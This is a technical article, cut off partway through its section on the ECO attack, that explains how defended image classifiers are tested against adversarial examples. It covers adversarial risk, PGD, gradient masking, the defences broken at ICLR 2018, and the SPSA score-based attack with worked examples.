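# Testing defended image classifiers with score-based and transfer attacks

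## What does it mean to call a defended classifier robust, and how can a test mislead?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture from its pixel values. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make it return the wrong label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a standard network that might recognise a tiger cat in a photograph and then, after a slight change to the pixels, label it a bus. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A defence is any change to the training, the network or the handling of its inputs that is meant to protect the classifier against such pictures.

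Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the number of papers proposing defences at over 200. A year later Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly show most of these papers to be incorrect. Often the test is at fault, because an attack fails and the defenders wrongly conclude that their classifier is robust.

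### Budget, scores and access

Carlini and colleagues call an altered image x′ adversarial if it lies close to a natural image x and the classifier gets it wrong. Close means that D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget. The usual measure for images is the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the common scale from 0 to 255, each pixel value can change by at most 8. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, where the same budget is written as 0.031.

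The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not alter the image's true class, which is false for large budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats any classifier. A classifier can therefore be called robust only within a stated budget and under a stated measure of distance. Real attackers need not keep to either, but Carlini and colleagues defend the convention, arguing that a classifier that fails under these narrow limits will almost certainly fail under wider ones.

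A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score as the label. Raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much of this process the attacker can see, and Brendel and colleagues sort attacks on that basis.

A white-box attack uses the network's parameters and its gradients, which measure how small changes to each pixel affect the output. A score-based attack sends images to the classifier and uses the scores it returns. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, for example, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may be very different from the original, and takes random steps towards the original while keeping the label wrong. A transfer attack does not query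 the target model during the search. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a source model and then tries them on the target, because examples that fool one network often fool another. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a later benchmark of attacks without access to the network's internals, uses the same categories and implements 29 methods that work from scores or labels.

Carlini and colleagues want the tester to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, whatever access the attacker has to the classifier. They take this from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only a key secret. A defender may also keep a secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

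### What defences do

Some defences retrain the network. The best known is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to label them correctly. Other defences leave the network unchanged and transform its input to try to remove the perturbation. JPEG compression is a simple example. PixelDefend is more elaborate and uses a generative model (a model of what natural images look like) to move each image towards a more probable one nearby.

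A defence can also add randomness, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount and padding it with a random border, so that the attacker never knows exactly which function the classifier will compute. Some defences refuse to classify suspicious images, such as those to which a generative model assigns a low probability. These defences need their own measure of success, since they can prevent an error without giving a correct label. Many published defences combine these methods, and a single method may account for all of the robustness claimed for the combination.

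### Adversarial risk, and which way a test errs

Ordinary accuracy is an average, and averages are easy to estimate from a sample. Robustness concerns the worst case around each image. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express it as the adversarial risk of a classifier f with parameters θ:

L(θ) = E[ max over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

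Here x is an image with true label y, ℓ is a loss that grows as the classifier does worse, and E is the average over images. The adversarial risk L(θ) averages the highest loss within the budget for each image. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L(θ) is the share of images with at least one error within the budget, and 1 − L(θ) is the true robust accuracy.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values that may all move at once. Random trials do not help much either: as Carlini and colleagues work out, a system that fails one time in a billion would get through a million random tests with a chance of failure just under 0.1%. So the tester substitutes an attack, a procedure A that takes the image and returns one candidate x′ = A(x, y) inside the budget, and measures

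L̂(θ, A) = E[ ℓ(f(A(x, y)), y) ]

The candidate is one of the points over which the maximum is taken, so the loss there cannot exceed the maximum, and L̂ ≤ L. Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk and an upper bound on robust accuracy. A report of "60% accuracy under attack" means that robust accuracy on the tested images is at most 60% and may be as low as zero.

The gap between L̂ and L is separate from sampling error, which comes on top of it. With a thousand test images and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about three percentage points either way. Testing more images shrinks that margin but doesn't narrow the gap between L̂ and L. Narrowing the gap requires a better attack, or several attacks combined so that an image counts as safe only if all of them fail on it. A bound from the other side requires a proof that no error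 exists within ε of an image. Such proofs exist for some networks, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that they covered only the specific images they had been carried out for, and that the best defences without proofs had far higher estimated robustness.

Uesato and colleagues call the gap the obscurity of the model to the attack:

Obscurity(θ, A) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, A)

The formula for robustness includes both the model and the attack, although the word "robust" suggests a property of the model alone. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with the high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans up each image before the classifier labels it. The denoiser had won a 2017 competition in which attackers did not know the defences. Its designers also reported a white-box test, in which they built adversarial examples on the bare classifier, without the denoiser, and passed them to the defended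 system. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 2, the system kept 75% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0% when they treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and followed its gradients from end to end. The defended system's gradients were usable, but the original test had used the bare classifier's gradients instead.

Obscurity cannot be computed exactly because the true risk is unknown. A stronger attack gives only a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues still find the concept useful because researchers can reason about it before running any tests, by asking whether the planned attack would find adversarial examples if they existed.

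### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It turns the search for an error into the minimisation of a function. Write s(x, j) for the logit of class j on input x. The margin loss that Uesato and colleagues use is

J(x) = s(x, y) − max over j ≠ y of s(x, j)

which is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival. J is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong, so the attacker wants to push it down. They work with logits because logits respond to the input in a more nearly linear way than probabilities do. Starting from a random point within the budget around the original image x₀, the attacker repeats the update

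x ← Π[ x − α ∇J(x) ]

in which ∇J(x) is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest image within ε of x₀. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, but lowering J calls for a minus.) Mądry and colleagues keep only the sign of each slope, so that every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by the full α. Take a pixel with the value 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. From 120, four steps in the same direction bring it to 128, and the projection cancels a fifth. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is an older and weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε and stops.

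Adversarial training uses this attack during training. Mądry and colleagues look for the parameters that minimise the adversarial risk. They search for the worst perturbation (the inner maximisation) and adjust the network to reduce its loss on that perturbation (the outer minimisation). In practice, for each batch of images, they run PGD against the current network and train on the perturbed images with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. They then attacked the trained network in several ways.

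| Attack on the trained network (ε = 8) | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy with ordinary training | transfer | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an independently trained copy | transfer | 64.2% |
| FGSM | white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | white-box | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. A tester with only the second row would have reported that attacks lowered the network's accuracy by barely more than a percentage point. Each figure is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative. The defence also reduces accuracy on clean images, since the figure in the first row is below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached after ordinary training.

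Two experiments help show how far the true figure might be below 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse errors, though they allowed that such attacks might miss isolated ones. Uesato and colleagues later attacked an adversarially trained network with SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores. The network kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is decent evidence for this one defence, but the conjecture offers no reassurance about defences whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

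### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One such defence replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The defended model still makes errors, and an attacker can find them by training a smooth substitute on the labels it returns. In one of the paper's experiments, a model was trained with perturbations of 0.15 (pixels from 0 to 1) and attacked with perturbations of 0.3. Examples built from the model's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, while examples built on a substitute fooled it 39% of the time. An attacker with full access did worse than one without, so the model's gradients must have been misleading. When the model was trained with perturbations of 0.3, both rates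 were near 1%.

Masking can arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how a network can learn it when the training examples come from FGSM. Training then lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM's single step reaches. The network can achieve this by having no errors nearby, or by distorting its gradients around each image so that the step lands on a harmless point. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes the second outcome as an inequality in which the loss at the FGSM point is far smaller than the maximum loss within the budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also offers evidence of this second outcome. Even undefended models easily classify FGSM examples built on such networks, so training had made the attack weaker.

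Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish these learned cases from defences whose design makes the gradient unreliable. They identify three ways this happens and give a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no proper derivative, such as rounding, or because its computation is numerically unstable. The attacker can run the defence unchanged in the forward direction and replace the problematic step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For a transformation that hardly changes the image, the approximation can be the identity function. Stochastic gradients come from a randomised defence. The gradient for one random draw can differ greatly from the next, so the attacker averages over many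 draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of computation on each image. The loop amounts to an extremely deep network, and gradients shrink towards zero or grow extremely large on their way back through it. The attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem in other variables so that no gradient has to pass through the loop.

Rounding errors can cause gradient masking even in a classifier with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on voting ballots, found gradients of exactly zero in two ordinary network types. These models were often so confident that they output 1 for one class and 0 for the other, at which point the limited precision of floating-point numbers reduces the gradient to zero. The attack worked again with a different loss function.

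### A staircase

One invented pixel is enough to see how this works. Let the clean value be x₀ = 101 and the budget ε = 8, so that the attacker may use anything from 93 to 109. The undefended classifier has the margin J(x) = 105 − x and therefore makes a mistake as soon as x passes 105. The defence rounds the input down to a multiple of 4 before the classifier receives it. The margin becomes a staircase:

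| Input x | After rounding | Margin J |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 96 | 9 |
| 101 | 100 | 5 |
| 105 | 104 | 1 |
| 109 | 108 | −3 |

The staircase is flat at x = 101, so its derivative is zero. PGD moves by a multiple of the derivative or by its sign, so it stays at 101, and the tester records a correct label. But every value from 108 upwards gives an error, and 108 is within the budget. For this image, the measured risk is 0 and the true risk is 1, so the obscurity is 1. Rounding moved the nearest error from just over 4 units away to 7, but an attack with a budget of 8 can still reach it.

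Now suppose the attacker ignores the derivative and uses only scores, comparing the margin at two points on either side of 101. At a distance of 4, J(105) = 1 and J(97) = 9, so the estimated slope is (1 − 9)/8 = −1, the same as for the undefended classifier. A step of 4 downhill leads to 105. Repeating the comparison there, with J(109) = −3 and J(101) = 5, gives −1 again, and another step of 4 reaches 109, where the label is wrong. But at a distance of 1 or less around 101, both points round to the same value and the estimate is zero, just like the derivative. BPDA would also succeed here, since replacing the rounding with the identity restores the slope of −1.

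A random starting point would land among the errors about one time in sixteen, so a tester with a few dozen restarts would break this toy defence by chance. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the errors can occupy a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a tester can't rely on random restarts to find them.

### Signs of a masked gradient

White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as attacks with less access, because a white-box attacker can do everything the others can. Athalye and colleagues treat a reversal of this order as a sign of masking. They are also suspicious when a single-step attack beats an iterative one, when random sampling finds errors that PGD missed, or when a larger perturbation budget brings no more successes. With no limit on the perturbation, any working attack should reach 100% success, since it could replace the image with one from another class.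 Carlini and colleagues also compare attacks on individual images, where a gradient-free attack should very rarely succeed if a gradient-based one fails. These comparisons are the main reason to run score-based and transfer attacks on a defence whose designers care only about white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not catch every case of masking.

Some recent defence papers test the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope from the gradient with a finite difference like the one above, in ten random directions per image and with step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.01, and finds only small mismatches. Any such comparison can mislead on the staircase, because with steps shorter than a stair, the exact derivative and the finite difference are both zero and so agree perfectly. *DRIFT* guards against this particular failure by also reporting the size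 of its gradients, which are clearly not zero.

To check a defence that compresses and rebuilds each image, *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of one compression model with random noise and repeated the attack. The results were comparable, so the real gradient had carried little information, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), measures that compare the gradients of different models cannot be applied to JPEG compression and become unstable for randomised defences.

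### The ICLR 2018 defences

Masking was common among defences that had passed peer review. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, each within the limits that its own paper had set.

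| Technique | Kind of masking | Data and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, 0.005 (l2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
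| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (l2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

(MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and l2 denotes a budget on the overall size of the change, here a root-mean-square average over the pixels. Where a paper combined its technique with adversarial training, the figure is for the technique alone.)

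Thermometer encoding is a real defense that works like the staircase. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, filled up to a mark like a thermometer, and the row changes only when the value crosses a threshold. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. Their paper also reported that examples transferred from another adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the combined defense had been trained against a weak attack.

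The paper that proposed random resizing and padding dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. But averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to reduce the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Two different attacks broke PixelDefend in the same year. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 9% with BPDA, and Uesato and colleagues reduced it to about 10% with SPSA, though they used only 100 images because each run took so much computation. Because the two attacks are unrelated and gave nearly the same figure, the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of either.

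Two of the rows need more caution. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure for detecting adversarial examples, and its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. It failed without any attack on the detector, because it missed examples that the underlying classifier got wrong with high confidence. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, was only partly broken. Adversarial examples exist among the images that its generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would pass them on unchanged and have no robustness. The real version finds its replacement images imprecisely, which kept the attack designed for the perfect version from working. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time, which makes 55% an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

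These counts describe one conference in one year, and testing has improved since, but masking still occurs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested a later group of defences with attacks designed for each one and found that most did not raise robustness even partially. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites newer cases. It reports that certain training settings lead to masking in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and that testers had been computing gradients incorrectly for defences that clean images with a diffusion model. It lists the problem as still evolving and finds no single test procedure that covers both fixed and randomised defences.

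## How does SPSA attack a classifier from its scores alone?

James Spall published simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) in 1992 as a method for minimising a function using only measurements of its value, when its derivative is unavailable. Uesato and colleagues turned it into an attack on image classifiers. The attack follows the same loop as PGD, moving downhill on the margin and projecting back into the budget, but it estimates the slope from the scores of slightly altered copies of the image. Because it needs only the final scores, it can still be run when a defence rounds the pixels or applies a long clean-up loop before passing the image to the network.

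Probabilities are almost as useful as logits here, because the difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. An attacker who sees only probabilities can therefore calculate the margin, unless the classifier is so confident that it outputs exactly 1 and 0.

### One step of the attack

Write f for the function to minimise, here the margin, and D for the number of pixel values in the image. At each step, the attacker does the following:

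1. Draw a random direction v, which is a list of D numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Query the classifier at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small distance. Every pixel moves in both queries.
3. Compute the estimate g = v · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ.
4. Repeat this for n directions and average the n estimates.
5. Move the image to x − α times that average, and project the result back into the budget.

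For example, the two-pixel function f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ has gradient (3, −1). Along the direction (1, 1), the score differs by 4δ between the two copies. Dividing by 2δ gives 2, and multiplying by the direction gives the estimate (2, 2). Along (1, −1), the difference is 8δ and the estimate is (4, −4). The first estimate has the wrong sign for the second pixel, but the mean of the two estimates is (3, −1), which equals the true gradient.

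Suppose the attack starts at pixel values (20, 50), where f = 10, with ε = 4 and α = 1. The first step leads to (17, 51), where f = 0. The second leads to (14, 52), but 14 is more than ε below the original value of 20, so the projection raises it to 16. At (16, 52) the margin is −4 and the classifier mislabels the image. The attack has used eight queries to get there, without computing any derivatives.

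Uesato and colleagues replace the plain step with Adam, an update rule that keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each pixel's step. They set both δ and Adam's learning rate to 0.01, used 8,192 directions per step and allowed at most 100 steps. Each attack started at a random point within the budget and stopped early if the margin fell below −5. Both values of 0.01 must be for pixels on a short scale such as 0 to 1, because Adam moves a pixel by roughly the learning rate at each step, and 100 steps would cover only about one unit on a scale from 0 to 255.

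With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, δ = 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels, more than the whole budget of 2 used on ImageNet. This is allowed because only the final image has to stay within the budget. A δ this large also helps SPSA get past rounding, as the wider comparison did on the staircase.

### Why the directions are +1 and −1

Spall's original formula divides by each component of v, because the slope at a pixel is the change in score divided by the distance that the pixel moved. Dividing gives the same result as multiplying only when the components are +1 or −1. In the example above, the slope along the direction (0.1, 1.2) is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, and dividing by the components gives (−9, −0.75). The estimate of −9 for the first pixel is far from its true slope of 3 because that pixel barely moved. SPSA therefore requires directions whose components have reciprocals with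 a finite mean and variance, which rules out the Gaussian distribution but allows the ±1 distribution.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), a closely related method, uses Gaussian directions. It avoids the problem by multiplying by v instead of dividing, and it estimates the gradient of the score averaged over a Gaussian distribution centered on the image. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) shows that ±1 directions give an estimate with a slightly smaller mean square than Gaussian ones, but that this relative advantage vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. The choice therefore matters little for images, which have many dimensions.

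### Noise, directions and queries

The average came out exactly right in the example because two directions were enough to cover two pixels. Real images have thousands of pixel values. If the slopes at the pixels are s₁, s₂ and so on, and f is close to a straight slope over the distance δ, one direction gives pixel i the estimate

gᵢ = sᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of sⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

The estimate for a pixel from one direction is the pixel's own slope plus the slopes of all the other pixels, each multiplied by a random sign. The other pixels' terms average to zero over many directions, but in a single estimate they can be much larger than the pixel's own slope. For the whole image, the expected squared error after n directions is (D − 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient. The table applies this formula to CIFAR-10 images and to ImageNet images at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, with two queries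 per direction and 100 steps.

| Pixel values | Directions per step | Queries per image | Error relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 128 | 25,600 | 4.9 times as long |
| 3,072 | 2,048 | 409,600 | 1.2 times |
| 3,072 | 8,192 | 1,638,400 | 0.6 times |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 128 | 25,600 | 34 times |
| 150,528 | 2,048 | 409,600 | 8.6 times |
| 150,528 | 8,192 | 1,638,400 | 4.3 times |

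An estimate that is mostly error can still be useful because the errors at successive steps point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the true part keeps a similar direction as long as the gradient changes slowly. Adam's running averages help the errors cancel. The query totals are upper limits, since an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds. Uesato and colleagues report that many of their attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

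Measuring the slope for each pixel value separately would remove this error, but one step would take 6,144 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 on an ImageNet image. The ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) attack works on single pixel values but updates only some of them at a time. Uesato and colleagues compared it with SPSA and NES on an undefended ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 100 images and ε = 2, and gave each attack up to 300 steps.

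| Estimates per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Under NES | Under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES are practically indistinguishable, and Uesato and colleagues consider the choice of gradient-free method relatively unimportant. The number of directions matters far more. A tester who had stopped at 256 directions would have credited this undefended network with 29% accuracy under attack. Small images are much easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, SPSA lowered an undefended network's accuracy from 94.5% to under 5% within 2,048 queries per image.

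Uesato and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of queries, SPSA found its first errors sooner with small batches of directions but found errors more reliably in the end with large ones. They chose large batches because they wanted the strongest attack. A real attacker might have to pay for each query or risk being noticed, and would choose differently. For a tester who owns the classifier, queries mostly take computing time.

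### Two defences that fell and one that held

JPEG compression shatters gradients by rounding the components of an image. Its designers originally tested this defence by building adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then compressing them. Uesato and colleagues repeated that kind of test on ImageNet with ε = 2 and a JPEG quality setting of 75. The classifier's accuracy was 15% with compression and 0% without it. When they ran SPSA on the compression and classifier together, so that every score included the effect of the rounding, accuracy fell to 0%. Like the guided denoiser's 75%, the 15% came from building the adversarial examples on the classifier without its defence.

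PixelDefend, which has a long clean-up loop, fell almost as far. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, the defence kept 75% accuracy against FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network, and about 10% against SPSA. With 100 images, chance alone can move the second figure by about six percentage points either way. Uesato and colleagues also replaced the clean-up procedure's original pixel-by-pixel search with gradient descent, and they acknowledge that exact values may differ between implementations. Neither the sample size nor the changed procedure could account for a fall of 65 percentage points. A longer search might also have found adversarial examples for some of the images that were still classified correctly.

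The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, again with ε = 8. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on two of the thousand images tested (0.2%).

This case serves as a control for the other two. Uesato and colleagues had no prior reason to suspect that the network's gradients were misleading. If the gradients were sound, SPSA should have done about as well as PGD or slightly worse, because it works from a noisy version of the same information. A large win for SPSA here would have suggested that it was the stronger attack, and its success against JPEG compression and PixelDefend would then have been weak evidence of gradient masking. The narrow gap also shows that SPSA was effective at these settings. A weak version would have left accuracy far above 47%, and its failure to beat PGD would have been uninformative.

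Uesato and colleagues also compared the final margins image by image and found that the two attacks reached similar values on almost every image. They rightly call this evidence far from conclusive, because two attacks that both follow the local slope downward could miss the same isolated errors.

### Reading a failed run

If accuracy stays high under SPSA, the classifier may be robust. But the attack may also have used too few directions or a badly chosen step, or the scores may be too flat or too noisy to reveal a slope. The tester can't tell which explanation is right from the final accuracy alone, and so has to record more than accuracy.

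A sensible first check is to run SPSA with the same settings on the same network without its defence. If accuracy does not fall close to zero, the attack is too weak to test the defence. A harder check is to run SPSA and PGD on an adversarially trained network of the same size, where the accuracies under the two attacks should be within a few percentage points of each other.

To check whether SPSA is using too few random directions, the tester can double their number and see whether accuracy falls. In the ResNet-50 experiment, each increase lowered accuracy, so the attack had been too weak and the early figures overstated the network's robustness. Accuracy begins to reflect the classifier's robustness only when adding directions no longer changes it. The tester can also estimate the gradient twice at the same image, using independent sets of directions, and compare the results. If the two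 estimates point in unrelated directions, they are almost entirely noise.

Two quantities are called the step size. The first is α, or the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the image. If it is too small, the image never gets near the edge of the budget, which you can check by measuring how far the pixels have moved. If it is too large, the margin jumps up and down from step to step without falling. Running the attack for longer is a related check. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied it to a white-box attack on two methods that clean images of web pages before an AI agent acts on them. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one method's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the other's by 15, so the shorter attack had clearly overstated the second method's robustness.

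The other quantity is δ, the distance between the image and the points at which the attacker queries the classifier. If δ is too small for the defence's rounding, as on the staircase, the logged score differences will include a long run of zeros, and the tester should then widen δ. Saturated probabilities can also produce zeros, and using logits solves that problem where a wider δ may not. If δ is very large, however, the estimate describes the average slope over a region much larger than the one in which the attack must find a misclassified image.

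A randomised defence is a reason to use a larger δ, because halving δ doubles the error that noise adds to each slope estimate. The tester can measure the noise by sending the same image many times and measuring the spread of the margin. If that spread is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the noise adds a typical error of about 7 to the slope measured from each pair of queries. *A Simultaneous Perturbation Weak Derivative Estimator for Stochastic Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance for noisy networks. For ±1 directions, *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (2026) calculates the best δ from the strength of the noise and the function's third derivatives, using a small pilot run to estimate the quantities it needs. Testers of image classifiers can use a cruder method, such as trying three or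 four values of δ and keeping the lowest accuracy for each image.

Raising the perturbation budget gives another check, because accuracy should eventually collapse under any defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* raised ε to 128/255 on ten pages, and accuracy under its two methods fell to 30% and 35%. The fall shows that the gradients carried some information. But this budget is just large enough to turn every page uniformly grey, so the remaining accuracy may partly reflect an attack that had not converged.

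If none of these changes lowers accuracy, and SPSA and PGD also agree on most individual images, robustness is the most plausible explanation. Even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Defenders can also alter the scores to mislead this kind of attack, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes.

### SPSA as a check in later papers

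After 2018, defenders began using SPSA to show that their own models' gradients were sound. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) used it on adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ε = 16, 4,096 directions and 100 steps. Their attack was targeted, so it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. One of the networks, an earlier defence called DENOISE, had 66.0% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy was 63.7% under SPSA on a sample of 1,000 images and 45.8% under 100-step PGD on the full test set. SPSA produced the chosen label on 1.9% of images, and PGD on 27.4%.

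Zoran and colleagues take SPSA's weaker result as further evidence against gradient masking, but they concede that the SPSA figures are not very informative. That concession deserves more weight than their conclusion, because an attack that hardly lowers accuracy on any of the networks would probably also have missed errors hidden by a masked gradient.

The same problem is more severe in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Kernel machines are classifiers that label an image by its similarity to the training images, and the paper examines whether they are naturally more robust than neural networks. It uses SPSA to check the PGD results, with only 16 directions per step for most models and 32 for one family. Its δ is at most 0.001, a tenth of the value Uesato and colleagues used.

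Even this small attack exposed one clear case of masking. Some kernel machines take a lot of computation to run, and a random-feature classifier approximates them by passing the image through random waves, 50,000 in this case. The Laplacian version draws some waves with extremely high frequencies. Its accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, was as follows:

| Budget ε (scale 0 to 255) | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
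|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 12 | 83.6% | 15.3% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker performance on this model to high frequencies, which dominate the exact gradient at any one point. PGD follows that gradient, whereas SPSA measures the change over a short distance and is less affected by them. Nobody had designed this model as a defence, but a tester who relied on PGD would have called it remarkably robust.

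For the other models, SPSA did worse than PGD, often by a wide margin, and the paper concludes that their gradients are not masked. On KMNIST with ε = 32, a Laplacian support vector machine, another type of kernel classifier, kept 76.3% accuracy under SPSA and 26.9% under PGD. PGD's success shows that the gradients were useful on many images, but not that PGD found nearly all the errors, and an attack that trails it by 49 points is too weak to find the rest. Uesato and colleagues could draw a stronger conclusion about adversarial training because their SPSA came within four points of PGD. The random-feature classifier shows that a run with 16 directions can catch severe masking, but it could easily miss milder masking.

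*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) goes through the signs of masking listed by Athalye and colleagues and also reports that white-box attacks harm its defence more than black-box attacks do. The paper doesn't give enough detail to make this result convincing by itself, since a badly tuned black-box attack would produce the same ordering.

SPSA still appears in new work, such as *DeepProv* (2025), which proposes a way to repair trained networks and includes SPSA among its attacks. But several other recent papers instead use Square Attack, a random search that estimates no gradient. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses Square Attack as its only score-based test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results under AutoAttack, a package that combines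 Square Attack with three white-box attacks, to rule out robustness that comes from masking. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls adding a gradient-free attack to such a package the standard remedy for masking.

The attack still needs enough queries after the switch. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) ran Square Attack with 100 queries per image, although it also reported results under the full AutoAttack package. With SPSA, 100 queries would be enough for only one step with 50 directions.

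## How does ECO search without estimating a gradient?

SPSA can fail because the tester chose a bad step size or too few directions, and such a failure looks much like robustness. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) proposed an attack that has neither setting. It moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget and uses the scores only to decide which way. Later papers call it ECO, after the last three words of the title, or sometimes Parsimonious or PBA.

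### Why the search can stay at the corners

ECO tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true class. Write gᵢ for the slope of this loss at pixel i and dᵢ for the change to that pixel. If the loss were a straight slope across the whole budget, it would be

ℓ(x + d, y) = ℓ(x, y) + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + …

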